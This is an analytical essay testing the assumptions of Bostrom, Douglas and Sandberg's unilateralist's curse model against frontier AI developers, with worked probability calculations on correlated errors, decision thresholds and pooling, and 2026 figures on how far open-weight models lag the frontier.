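# How far the unilateralist's curse applies to frontier AI developers: testing the model's assumptions

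## The simple model and its assumptions

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning actors to take harmful steps too often when any one of them can act alone. The actors want the same thing and judge each step as honestly as they can, but their judgments differ, and the actor who goes ahead is the one who judges the step most favourably. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg set out the effect with a simple mathematical model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

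"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example from geoengineering. In it, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, and each considers whether doing so would be good. Nineteen decide that it would not. The twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead despite the others' refusals, and the earth's average temperature drops by almost one degree.

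Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, seem to resemble the twenty nations. Several of them can start a large training run, deploy a model or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without the others' consent, and the effects can reach everyone. How far the resemblance goes depends on the assumptions behind the unilateralist's curse model.

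### How the result follows

In the simple model, N actors each decide whether to take the same step. The step's true value, V\*, is its net effect on the common good, so the step does harm if V\* is negative. None of the actors knows V\*. Each forms an estimate, which equals V\* plus an error, and proceeds if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent draws from one distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

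Now take a harmful step, so that V\* is below zero. An actor proceeds by mistake when its error is big enough to lift the estimate over zero, that is, when the error exceeds −V\*. It holds back with probability F(−V\*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V\*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one of them proceeds is whatever remains:

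P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

For their worked case Bostrom and colleagues use normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and an error spread σ (the standard deviation) of 1. A step with V\* = −1 is then about as harmful as a typical error in judging it is large. A single actor takes such a step 16% of the time. With two actors the figure is 29%, with three 40%, with four 49.9%, with five 58% and with ten 82%. (The article has the probability passing 50% at four agents. The exact value falls just short, and the fifth agent carries it over.)

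As N grows, P approaches 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper that preceded the article, proves this in a note and gives one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the step's harm exceeds that limit, nobody makes a big enough mistake to take the step. Normally distributed errors have no such limit.

Only the ratio of V\* to σ matters. At least one of five actors takes a mildly harmful step (V\* = −0.5) 84% of the time, while a single actor would take it 31% of the time. At V\* = −2 the figures are 11% and 2%. The curse therefore makes a mildly harmful step likely, and it multiplies the small risk of a gravely harmful one by almost the number of actors. The expected loss (V\* times P) for five actors is largest at about V\* = −1, because milder steps do less harm and worse ones are rarely taken.

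The same mechanism produces the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what the item is worth, the highest estimate wins, and the winner has probably overpaid. The average estimate in a large group tends to be good, which is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, but the highest estimate gets worse as the group grows. With five normally distributed estimates, the highest exceeds the true value by 1.16σ on average. When one actor is enough, the outcome depends on the highest estimate rather than the average.

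Adding actors makes a beneficial step more likely to be taken. If V\* = +1, a lone actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but a group of five loses the benefit only if all five hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. The asymmetry between harmful and beneficial steps comes entirely from the rule that one actor is enough to take the step. When every actor must take part, good steps fail too often instead. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

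Every actor in the model serves the common good and they differ only in their estimates of it, so the curse does not depend on greed. It does not depend on optimism either, because the errors are symmetric around zero and the typical actor gets V\* right on average. Real actors may be both self-interested and optimistic, and the 2013 notes treat each as a further problem on top of the curse. Optimism raises the risk even for a single actor. Pessimism lowers it and can offset the curse for a while, but adding actors still raises P as long as some mistaken "yes" remains possible.

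### What the model takes for granted

The model depends on six assumptions. The table lists each with Bostrom and colleagues' wording and a question to ask when someone invokes the curse about an AI decision.

| Assumption | Wording in the article | Question for an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Each estimate contains "a random independent error" | Do the developers lean on the same tests, data and arguments, so that they would all be wrong together? |
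| A value that does not depend on who acts | "the value of *X* is assumed to be independent of *who* undertakes *X*" | Would the same training run or release do the same good and harm in any developer's hands? |
| Act or refrain | Agents are "each considering whether to undertake an initiative" | Is there one yes-or-no choice, or are the developers choosing how fast and how far to go? |
| A common goal | "all agents act for the common good" | What does the developer itself stand to gain or lose by proceeding? |
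| Equal accuracy | One distribution F supplies every error, with agents "only differing in the noisy data" | Do some developers know much more than others about the risks of this step? |
| Action on one's own estimate alone | The result holds "if each agent acts on her own personal judgment" | Does the developer consult others, or draw any conclusion from the fact that they have held back? |

N, the number of actors able to take a step, also requires careful counting, because actors who judged the step harmful may never have built the means to take it. The standard examples involve irreversible steps, but a milder form of the curse applies to reversible ones.

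In a note in the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents will probably have different starting beliefs, have overlapping information and be unsure how many other agents there are. The result follows mathematically from the model's assumptions, so it remains valid even if they don't describe real agents. But each assumption that fails changes how far the result applies in practice, and some failures make it apply more while others make it apply less.

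### Would a rational actor fall for it?

People object most readily to the assumption that each actor acts on its own estimate alone. They argue that a sensible actor who understood the situation would never do so.

An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else takes the step. If the others follow their own estimates, their holding back is evidence that each of them judged the step harmful. The actor should therefore estimate the step's value assuming that all the others think it a bad idea, in which case one favourable estimate doesn't count for much. Experienced bidders do something similar at auctions. They bid less than they think the item is worth, because winning will be a sign that they guessed too high, a practice economists call bid shading.

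In a toy case in the notes to the working paper, each actor sees either a green light or a red one, and green is correct 75% of the time. Suppose also that red is equally reliable, that good and bad steps are equally common, and that each of five actors proceeds on green. An actor who sees green then affects the outcome only when the other four saw red. In that case, the green cancels one red and the remaining three make the odds 27 to 1 that the step is harmful, so the actor should hold back.

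But if all five reason this way and never proceed, the others' inaction carries no information, and a green light is again a good reason to proceed. Each actor should instead proceed on a green light only some of the time. The best frequency is 43% for five actors and 15% for fifteen. Bostrom and colleagues make the general point that the more actors there are, the less often each should act on a favourable signal.

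Following the best rule only partly solves the problem. When a step is harmful, five actors who follow the rule still take it 43% of the time, compared with 76% if each simply acted on its own signal. When a step is good, they miss it 14% of the time. One actor deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time in either case, and a majority vote among the five would be wrong 10% of the time. The best rule does limit the risk from adding more actors. The chance of a harmful step stays a little above 42% however many join, whereas it approaches certainty if each acts on its own signal.

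Real estimates come in degrees, so an actor can be more cautious by raising its threshold, the estimate above which it proceeds. The simple model sets this threshold at zero. To calculate the optimal threshold, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible steps are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, and that every actor knows this and uses the same threshold. The optimal threshold is then 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors, each should therefore proceed only if it estimates a step's value at more than one standard deviation of the estimation error above zero.

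The next table shows the effect for a step that is harmful by one unit and for one that is beneficial by one unit. For comparison, it includes a joint decision based on the pooled estimate, which is the average of all four actors' estimates. All the figures are calculated from the assumptions above, not from data.

| Decision rule | Harmful step taken (V\* = −1) | Beneficial step missed (V\* = +1) |
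|---|---|---|
| One actor, threshold 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Four actors, each with threshold 0 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| Four actors, each with threshold 1 | 9% | 6% |
| Four actors, joint decision on the pooled estimate | 2% | 2% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the curse but loses some benefits. Pooling removes more of the curse and loses fewer benefits, because it uses information that the four otherwise keep to themselves.

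Bostrom and colleagues accept in principle the objection that sufficiently rational agents can manage the curse without talking to each other, but they reply that hardly anyone is in a position to do so. An agent would need to know the number of actors, the distribution of true values and the distribution of errors, and be confident that everyone else is running the same calculation. People also have limited ability to compute, and the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend a cruder "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position should reduce its likelihood of acting alone to the level that would be expected to lift the curse. It can do this by sharing information, by discounting its own estimate, or by deferring to a group procedure such as a majority vote even if it still privately disagrees.

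That reply depends on a claim about psychology, namely that people won't make the correction unprompted. Experimenters can check it.

### What people do when one decision is enough

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants in total, and three supplementary studies with another 847. In every study, the people who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers. Others were economic games with members of the public.

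They found two opposing tendencies. People often impose an event when it looks only slightly better than the alternative on the information they have, even though others might know more. This is the simple model's naive rule, or close to it. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad surprise, so they sometimes pass up an event that looks desirable. The readiness to act is usually stronger, so people impose too often. But when only a few people can impose and they know the stakes are high, the fear of sole responsibility reduces the excess.

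The fifth experiment shows the size of the gap. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of that experiment, gives the rules. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member imposes B. Each member privately receives a signal pointing to one of the boxes. The signal's stated strength, between 51% and 100%, is its chance of being right. Each member decides in advance how strong a signal for B must be for them to impose B.

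If all members use the same cut-off, the best one is about 67% in a group of two, 74% in a group of three, 82% in a group of five and 97% in a group of fifty. People's actual cut-offs barely changed with group size. In Baldava's approximation to the data, the average cut-off was about 76% when the prize was one cent and 4.4 percentage points higher when it was a dollar, and it rose by only a fortieth of a percentage point with each additional member.

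In a group of three, a participant with the average cut-off was cautious enough for a cent and somewhat too cautious for a dollar. In a group of five, the same cut-off was too bold by about six points for a cent and two for a dollar, and in a group of fifty it was far too bold. Averages also make a group look more cautious than it is, because a single member can impose on everyone. In Baldava's approximation, individual cut-offs have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so roughly one member in six would impose on a signal of 62% or less. These numbers are a third party's fit to the data and deserve less weight than the direction of the findings, but they agree with what Lewis and colleagues report.

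The experiments as described don't settle how far this result applies to frontier AI. Participants held back most when there were few of them and the stakes were high, which is also the situation of frontier developers. This suggests that the formula with a threshold of zero overstates the danger there. But a decision about a dollar is very different from a decision about a frontier model, and researchers who responded to a scenario only said what they would do. If participants held back because they would feel solely responsible for the outcome, that restraint may also be weaker in a developer that expects a rival to take the same step next month.

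### Where the curse bites

Fear of responsibility is one of several restraints on unilateral action. The others bear on the awkward fact that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries would have voted down. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents, he would presumably have kept them secret.

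"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that successful unilateral acts may be more memorable than failed ones. It also suggests that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse did some good by offsetting that deference. If strong pressures against acting alone remain, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. Someone who applies the model to a real decision therefore has to know what else discourages the actors from acting alone.

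Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it often matters, because societies have built institutions that catch individual errors. His example is a researcher whose software picks out a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. Because many competitors run similar searches, the curse implies that the researcher should hesitate. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages that exist to find dangers. Similarly, in markets, most entrepreneurs who back an idea that everyone else thinks is worthless are wrong, but society still gains from their attempts.

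In the model's terms, Armstrong describes a change in what the step means. Passing a molecule on for further testing may well have a positive V\* even when the V\* of selling the drug is negative. Similarly, within an AI company, training an AI model for study and releasing it to the public are different steps with different true values, and an internal "yes" matters less if there is a competent and independent check between the two.

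Armstrong argues that the protection fails in three kinds of situation. The first is tail risks, small probabilities of extreme harm, which come up so seldom that institutions never learn to handle them. He points to experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, where researchers relied on review procedures built for ordinary science. The second is under-regulated areas, where nobody is there to catch the mistake, as when manufacturers put lead into petrol in the 1920s. The third is new technologies, which usually arrive before any rules do. A large technology company can release an innovation to a huge number of people before regulators respond, and if the product is popular as well as harmful, regulators may never manage to withdraw it. He thinks smaller firms have less reason to worry about the curse, since regulators can more easily reverse their actions.

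Armstrong described future artificial intelligence, as distinct from the AI of 2016, as all three at once. In his remark about tail risks, he argues that where data are scarce, conclusions depend on each actor's model of the world, and actors end up far apart. In the formula, this means a larger σ, the spread of the actors' errors. Doubling σ in the baseline case, with five actors and V\* still at −1, raises the chance that somebody takes the harmful step from 58% to 84%.

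## Who is able to act, and how good their judgment is

The calculation with a doubled σ assumed five actors with equally poor judgment. Real developers differ greatly in what they know, and the number able to take a given step changes from month to month.

### Counting the developers

N depends on which step is being considered and when. Thousands of organisations could publish the weights of a small model, but only a few could train a system stronger than any that exists. A developer counts towards N if it has the chips, staff and data for the step and nobody else can stop it.

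Four or five developers are at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and plausibly xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives late-2026 scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta score between the two.

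Most other developers lack the compute, the processing power used to train and run models, to take the lead. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. But developers with less compute can stay close behind. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's combined scale for scoring models. By Epoch's estimates, one of them speculative, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute.

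Followers therefore join the count after a delay. Most measurements of that delay concern open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best of these trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score to when that open-weight model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release in November, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

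The lag is usually longer in cyberattack skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models and found the better one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

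A model can also match the leading models on general tests but lack the skill that makes a step dangerous. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed well below the most recent frontier models at cyberattacks.

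The true lags may be longer than the published ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside companies may serve open models in degraded form, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Raschka adds that companies may reach a score in private before they release anything. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to grow to as much as nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

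All of these figures measure how long ago the frontier was where a follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this differs from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Counting N for a future date requires a forecast of the second. Between January and April 2026, Moonshot's best score on Epoch's index rose by 3.4 points. At that pace, it would have needed about six months to reach the level of GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out on 23 April. But Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and Raschka puts the model 95 days behind on the day the weights came out. Counting back 95 days from the planned date gives late April, so Moonshot seems to have needed about three months. The comparison is loose because the two indexes differ, but it shows how far off such a forecast can be.

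The table applies the lags to one step, publishing the weights of a system as capable as the best public one in December 2026. When each developer joins is a rough judgment that assumes the lags stay the same. The percentages come from the simple model with V\* = −1 and σ = 1.

| How long everyone must hold back | Developers able to take the step by then | N | Chance that someone takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
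| A few weeks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, perhaps xAI | 5 | 58% |
| Three months | Moonshot as well | 6 | 65% |
| Seven months | Z.ai and Amazon as well | 8 | 75% |
| A year | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi as well | 11 | 85% |

If the danger is cyberattacks, Moonshot probably belongs a row lower. The list may also grow. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in November 2025 that more and more Chinese companies were developing models at the open-weight frontier.

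A company counts as one actor only if it makes deployment decisions as a single body. Suppose that a research division and a product division can each deploy a model without the other's consent. Five such companies contain ten actors, and the chance of a harmful step rises from 58% to 82%. If both divisions must agree, the chance falls to 12%, and all five companies fail to take a beneficial step (V\* = +1) in only about 2 of every 1,000 cases. These figures assume that the two divisions err independently. In practice they probably rely on the same test results, so requiring a second approval reduces the risk by less than calculated here.

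For disclosures, each individual counts as a separate actor. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Similarly, everyone who understands a dangerous finding inside an AI company is a potential unilateralist.

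Governments can reduce N by forbidding a step, but only within their own borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country follows its own law, the country that judges the step most favourably is the most likely to allow it. The curse then applies to governments instead of companies.

### Those who chose not to build

A count of the actors able to take a step leaves out those who judged it harmful and so never built the means to take it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this when they discuss who should vote on a step, since a vote among only those able to take it would lean towards going ahead.

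In the hydrogen bomb example from "The Unilateralist's Curse", a group apparently acquired the ability to act because it favoured acting. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive* magazine believed that this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. A count of those already known to have the secret would have left them out.

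Selecting developers by their earlier judgment can greatly raise the chance that one of them takes a harmful step. In a simple example, each developer judges a step twice, once when deciding whether to build the ability and again when deciding whether to use it. The step is harmful (V\* = −1), and only developers whose first estimate is above zero build the ability. If a developer's second error is independent of its first, each developer that builds the ability still proceeds 16% of the time. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, each proceeds 39% of the time. With three such developers, the chance that at least one takes the step is then 78%, compared with 40% under the simple formula with N = 3.

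Founders can fear AI and still lean towards building it, because the selection concerns estimates of V\*. A person can fear AI greatly while believing that one more careful developer would improve matters, and among worried people, only those who believed this had a reason to start a company. People who had warned about the dangers of AI helped to found OpenAI in 2015, and some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

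Departures are just as hard to interpret. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, which is what we would expect if cautious people tend to leave developers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in 2024 and publicly complained that safety had lost out to products. He then joined Anthropic, so a cautious judge moved from one developer to another.

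A better test would be to ask people inside and outside the companies about the same step. Even then, a more favourable view inside wouldn't prove selection, because insiders may have seen reassuring evidence that outsiders haven't. And a high estimate of AI risk in general doesn't show what someone thinks V\* is for the next release.

One reason to expect weaker selection in AI than in the calculation above is that most organisations that can't train a frontier model lack the money or the chips, whatever they think of the risk. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu AI has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. When a developer falls behind for that reason, we learn nothing about its judgment. So the selection effect is probably real but smaller than a jump from 40% to 78%.

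### One poor judge among good ones

The simple model also assumes that every actor judges equally well. If four developers have good information, with σ = 0.5, and face the usual harmful step with V\* = −1, each proceeds only if it overestimates the step's value by more than two standard deviations. The chance that at least one does is 9%. Adding a fifth developer with σ = 2 raises the chance that somebody takes the step to 37%, because that developer proceeds if its error exceeds only half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time.

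The fifth developer accounts for most of the danger. If the other four never made a mistake, the chance of a mistake would fall only from 37% to 31%, but if the fifth were as reliable as the others, it would fall to 11%. Better evidence therefore helps most when it goes to the developer who has the least.

The relative difference is greater for more serious harms. If V\* = −2, at least one of the four accurate developers takes the step in about one in eight thousand cases, while the inaccurate one takes it in 16% of cases. An average σ for the group would hide this difference, so an estimate for a real decision has to consider the least accurate developer separately.

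### Who has the evidence

Nobody can look up a developer's σ, but developers clearly differ in what they know, and the leading companies have findings that others don't. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that in December 2026 leading AI companies told the US government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported a new theoretical method of attack, found with models it had not released, and said that nobody could yet use it in practice. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirmed that his company had been briefed but said he couldn't give all the details. A developer outside this group would have to judge, without those details, whether it was too dangerous to publish the weights of a model with strong mathematical skills.

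Companies that keep their weights private also learn more after release. They can watch how customers use a model, detect misuse and change the safeguards. As AISI explains, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses these options, because people can run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. The developer therefore has less incident data to draw on when judging its next release.

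Testing also takes money and compute, and followers have less of both. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no test results on the model's cyber capabilities, its safeguards, or its resistance to attackers who try to hijack it while it works as an agent. Z.ai may have run such tests privately. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, so outsiders have little evidence about a model's safety when its developer publishes nothing.

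CAISI ran the missing tests in the weeks after the release. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Z.ai may have made the claim as marketing, or it may have believed it because the model did better on familiar public tests. If Z.ai believed the claim, it misjudged its own model's coding skill, which is easier to judge than the consequences of a release.

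Government testing could narrow such differences if it reached the least-informed developers before they acted. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 came after anyone could download the weights, too late to affect the decision to release them, though the results could improve later decisions.

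### Poor information and poor use of it

A developer with little evidence can still behave sensibly if it knows how little it has. It can combine its estimate with a prior, which is what it expected of such steps before it looked at this one. If the prior has mean m and variance 1, and the developer's estimate is x, its best guess of the true value is

(x + σ²m) / (1 + σ²)

The larger σ is, the more weight the prior gets. Suppose the inaccurate developer, with σ = 2, expects steps of this kind to be mildly harmful (m = −0.5). The formula becomes (x − 2)/5, so the developer should proceed only if its estimate is above 2. It then takes the step with V\* = −1 only 7% of the time instead of 31%. In the group of five, this one change reduces the chance of a harmful step from 37% to 15%.

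The same rule makes the inaccurate developer miss a beneficial step (V\* = +1) 69% of the time. This does almost no harm when the four accurate developers can also act, because one of them will nearly always take a good step. A poorly informed developer can therefore be cautious with little loss of benefit when better-informed developers have the same option.

The benefit depends entirely on the prior. If m is zero, the formula shrinks the estimate towards zero but never changes its sign, so the developer still proceeds wrongly 31% of the time. With an optimistic prior of +0.5, the allowance does harm. The developer now proceeds on any estimate above −2 and takes the harmful step 69% of the time. Modesty about one's own evidence is no protection if one falls back on the belief that releases usually turn out well. (The separate correction for being the only one in favour, which raises the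 threshold as N grows, still applies in each case.)

The release of Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer had poor information or used it poorly. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of the model on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

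Because those results were public, Moonshot almost certainly knew the basic facts about what its model could do. The release doesn't prove that it ignored them. It could have reasoned that attackers gain little from a model well below the frontier, and that researchers and defenders gain from open weights. But the owners of stronger closed models can watch for misuse and withdraw access, which nobody can do with Kimi K3. People with the same test results could weigh those points differently.

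It would be more informative to know whether any test result could have changed the decision to release. A developer can state before a test what finding would make it hold back. If the result is then worse than that finding, what the developer does next shows whether it acts on its evidence. If no finding would have stopped the release, the developer's σ is irrelevant, and better tests won't reduce the risk.

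## How shared errors change the calculation

A flaw in a widely used safety test misleads every developer that relies on it, all in the same direction. The simple model excludes this possibility because it treats each developer's error as independent. Frontier developers run many of the same tests and read the same research, so they probably share some of their error.

Shared errors weaken the curse because a group of developers who think alike is less likely to include one with an unusually favourable view. But they make the curse harder to correct, because these developers have less to learn from one another.

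### Splitting the error in two

Suppose that each developer's error has a shared part, which is the same for everyone, and a private part of its own. Nobody knows beforehand whether the shared part will make a step look better or worse than it is. The error correlation, ρ, is the shared part's fraction of the error variance. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 all developers make the same error. With normally distributed errors, this gives

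error of developer i = σ × (√ρ · S + √(1−ρ) · Eᵢ)

Here S is a random draw shared by all developers, and Eᵢ is a separate draw for each developer. All the draws come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square roots keep the standard deviation of each developer's total error at σ, so changing ρ changes only how much of that error is shared.

For any given value of S, only the private parts still vary, and they are independent, so the simple formula applies again. Take five developers, a step with V\* = −1, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. If S = 0, each developer holds back 92% of the time, and at least one proceeds 34% of the time. If S = 1, every estimate rises by 0.71 and the chance that somebody proceeds is 87%. If S = −1, every estimate falls by 0.71 and the chance is only 4%. Averaging over all the values of S, weighted by how likely each one is, gives 41%.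 In general,

P = 1 − average over S of Φ((−V\*/σ − √ρ · S) / √(1−ρ))^N

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from that normal distribution is no larger than x. The table gives the results for five developers and V\* = −1. Like the other calculated figures below, they illustrate the model and don't come from data.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Chance that at least one of five takes the harmful step | Equivalent number of independent actors |
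|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 51.1% | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1 |

The last column shows how many independent actors would produce the same chance of harm. Five developers with ρ = 0.5 are about as dangerous as three independent ones.

Each developer takes the harmful step 16% of the time whatever the value of ρ, so on average 0.8 of the five do so. But correlated mistakes tend to happen together, so the same average number of mistakes falls on fewer occasions. When at least one developer takes the step, an average of 1.4 do so if errors are independent and 1.9 if ρ = 0.5.

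Adding developers still raises the risk, but more slowly. With ρ = 0.5, going from five developers to ten raises the chance of a harmful step from 41% to 54%, compared with 82% for ten independent developers. The five extra developers raise the risk as much as adding 1.4 independent developers would.

The equivalent number of independent developers also depends on how harmful the step is. For five developers with ρ = 0.5, it is 2.8 at V\* = −0.5 and 3.8 at V\* = −2. Correlation therefore gives less protection against the most harmful steps, at least when errors are normally distributed. At V\* = −2, the chance that somebody takes the step is 11% if errors are independent and still 8% at ρ = 0.5.

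All these comparisons hold the total error fixed, so the shared part replaces some of the private part. A common blind spot might instead add to developers' private errors. If five developers keep their independent errors of σ = 1 and acquire a shared error of the same size, ρ is again 0.5, but the total σ rises to 1.41. The chance that at least one developer takes the step with V\* = −1 is then 55%, almost the same as the original 58%. For V\* = −2, it more than doubles, from 11% to 24%. Finding that developers share a blind spot is therefore reassuring only if their total error is no larger than we had assumed.

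### How far the highest estimate overshoots

If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the highest estimate exceeds the true value, on average, by √(1−ρ) times as much as it would if the estimates were independent.

Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to derive the averages of ranked values at any correlation ρ from those of independent values. A proof in *The graph alignment problem* (2024) contains the key step. The shared part of the error moves every estimate equally, so it can't affect which one is highest. The highest error is therefore the shared part plus the highest private part. Because the shared part averages zero, the average highest error equals the average highest private part, which is proportional to √(1−ρ).

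For five developers, the average overshoot falls from 1.16σ with independent errors to 0.82σ at ρ = 0.5 and 0.52σ at ρ = 0.8. The overshoot scales with the square root of 1 − ρ, so 71% of it remains even when half the error variance is shared.

The rule gives the average overshoot, which isn't enough to calculate the chance of a harmful step. At ρ = 1 the average overshoot is zero, but the developers still have a 16% chance of taking the step when V\* = −1, because their shared estimate is sometimes too high.

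### A smaller correction for acting alone

When actors share errors, the fact that others hold back is weaker evidence that the step is harmful, so an actor has less reason to raise its threshold for acting. With two actors, this adjustment gets smaller but doesn't disappear, although a commenter on the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* suspected that the whole adjustment would go "out the window" if errors weren't independent.

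Under the assumptions of the original threshold calculation, an actor should proceed if the sum of its own estimate and the other actor's expected estimate, given that the other is holding back, is above zero. With independent errors, that sum is zero when the actor's own estimate is at a threshold of 0.54. When errors are correlated, the other's estimate is probably close to the actor's own, so if it is below the threshold, it is unlikely to be far below. The optimal threshold therefore falls to about 0.39 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.25 at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 1 it is zero, because the other actor's decision adds nothing to what the first already knows.

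An actor that wrongly assumes errors are independent will therefore be a little too cautious when deciding whether to act alone. The same assumption is much more dangerous when developers pool their judgments.

### Why pooling suffers more than the curse

Averaging works because private errors partly cancel. The shared part is the same in every estimate, so it remains in the average however many estimates go into it. The variance of the pooled estimate's error is

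σ² × (ρ + (1−ρ)/N)

If five developers make independent errors, a joint decision based on their pooled estimate takes a step with V\* = −1 1.3% of the time. This rises to 9.8% when the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, and to 13.8% when ρ = 0.8. By symmetry, the joint decision misses a step with V\* = +1 equally often.

Correlation reduces the benefit of pooling faster than it reduces the curse. The variance formula implies that N pooled estimates are as precise as N / (1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five pooled estimates are only as precise as 1.7 independent ones, but five developers acting alone are as dangerous as 3.1 independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, the figures are 2.8 and 4.1.

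Pooling is still worthwhile. At ρ = 0.5, it cuts the chance of a harmful step from 41% to 10%. But a single developer deciding for everyone would take the step 16% of the time, so most of the gain comes from making one decision instead of five. Sharing information lowers the risk by only another six percentage points, compared with almost fifteen if the errors were independent.

Correlated errors also weaken the one advantage of unilateral action, which is that a group rarely misses a good step. At ρ = 0.5, all five developers wrongly hold back from a step with V\* = +1 in 1.5% of cases, compared with 0.01% if their errors are independent.

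Adding developers to the pool doesn't help much if they tend to make the same errors. At ρ = 0.5, a sixth developer reduces the chance of a harmful joint decision from 9.8% to 9.5%, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 7.9%. An outside evaluator who judges no better than a single developer, but whose error is independent because they use a different kind of evidence, would help more. If the group weights the evaluator's estimate and its own average by their accuracy, adding the evaluator instead of a sixth developer reduces the chance to 5.1%.

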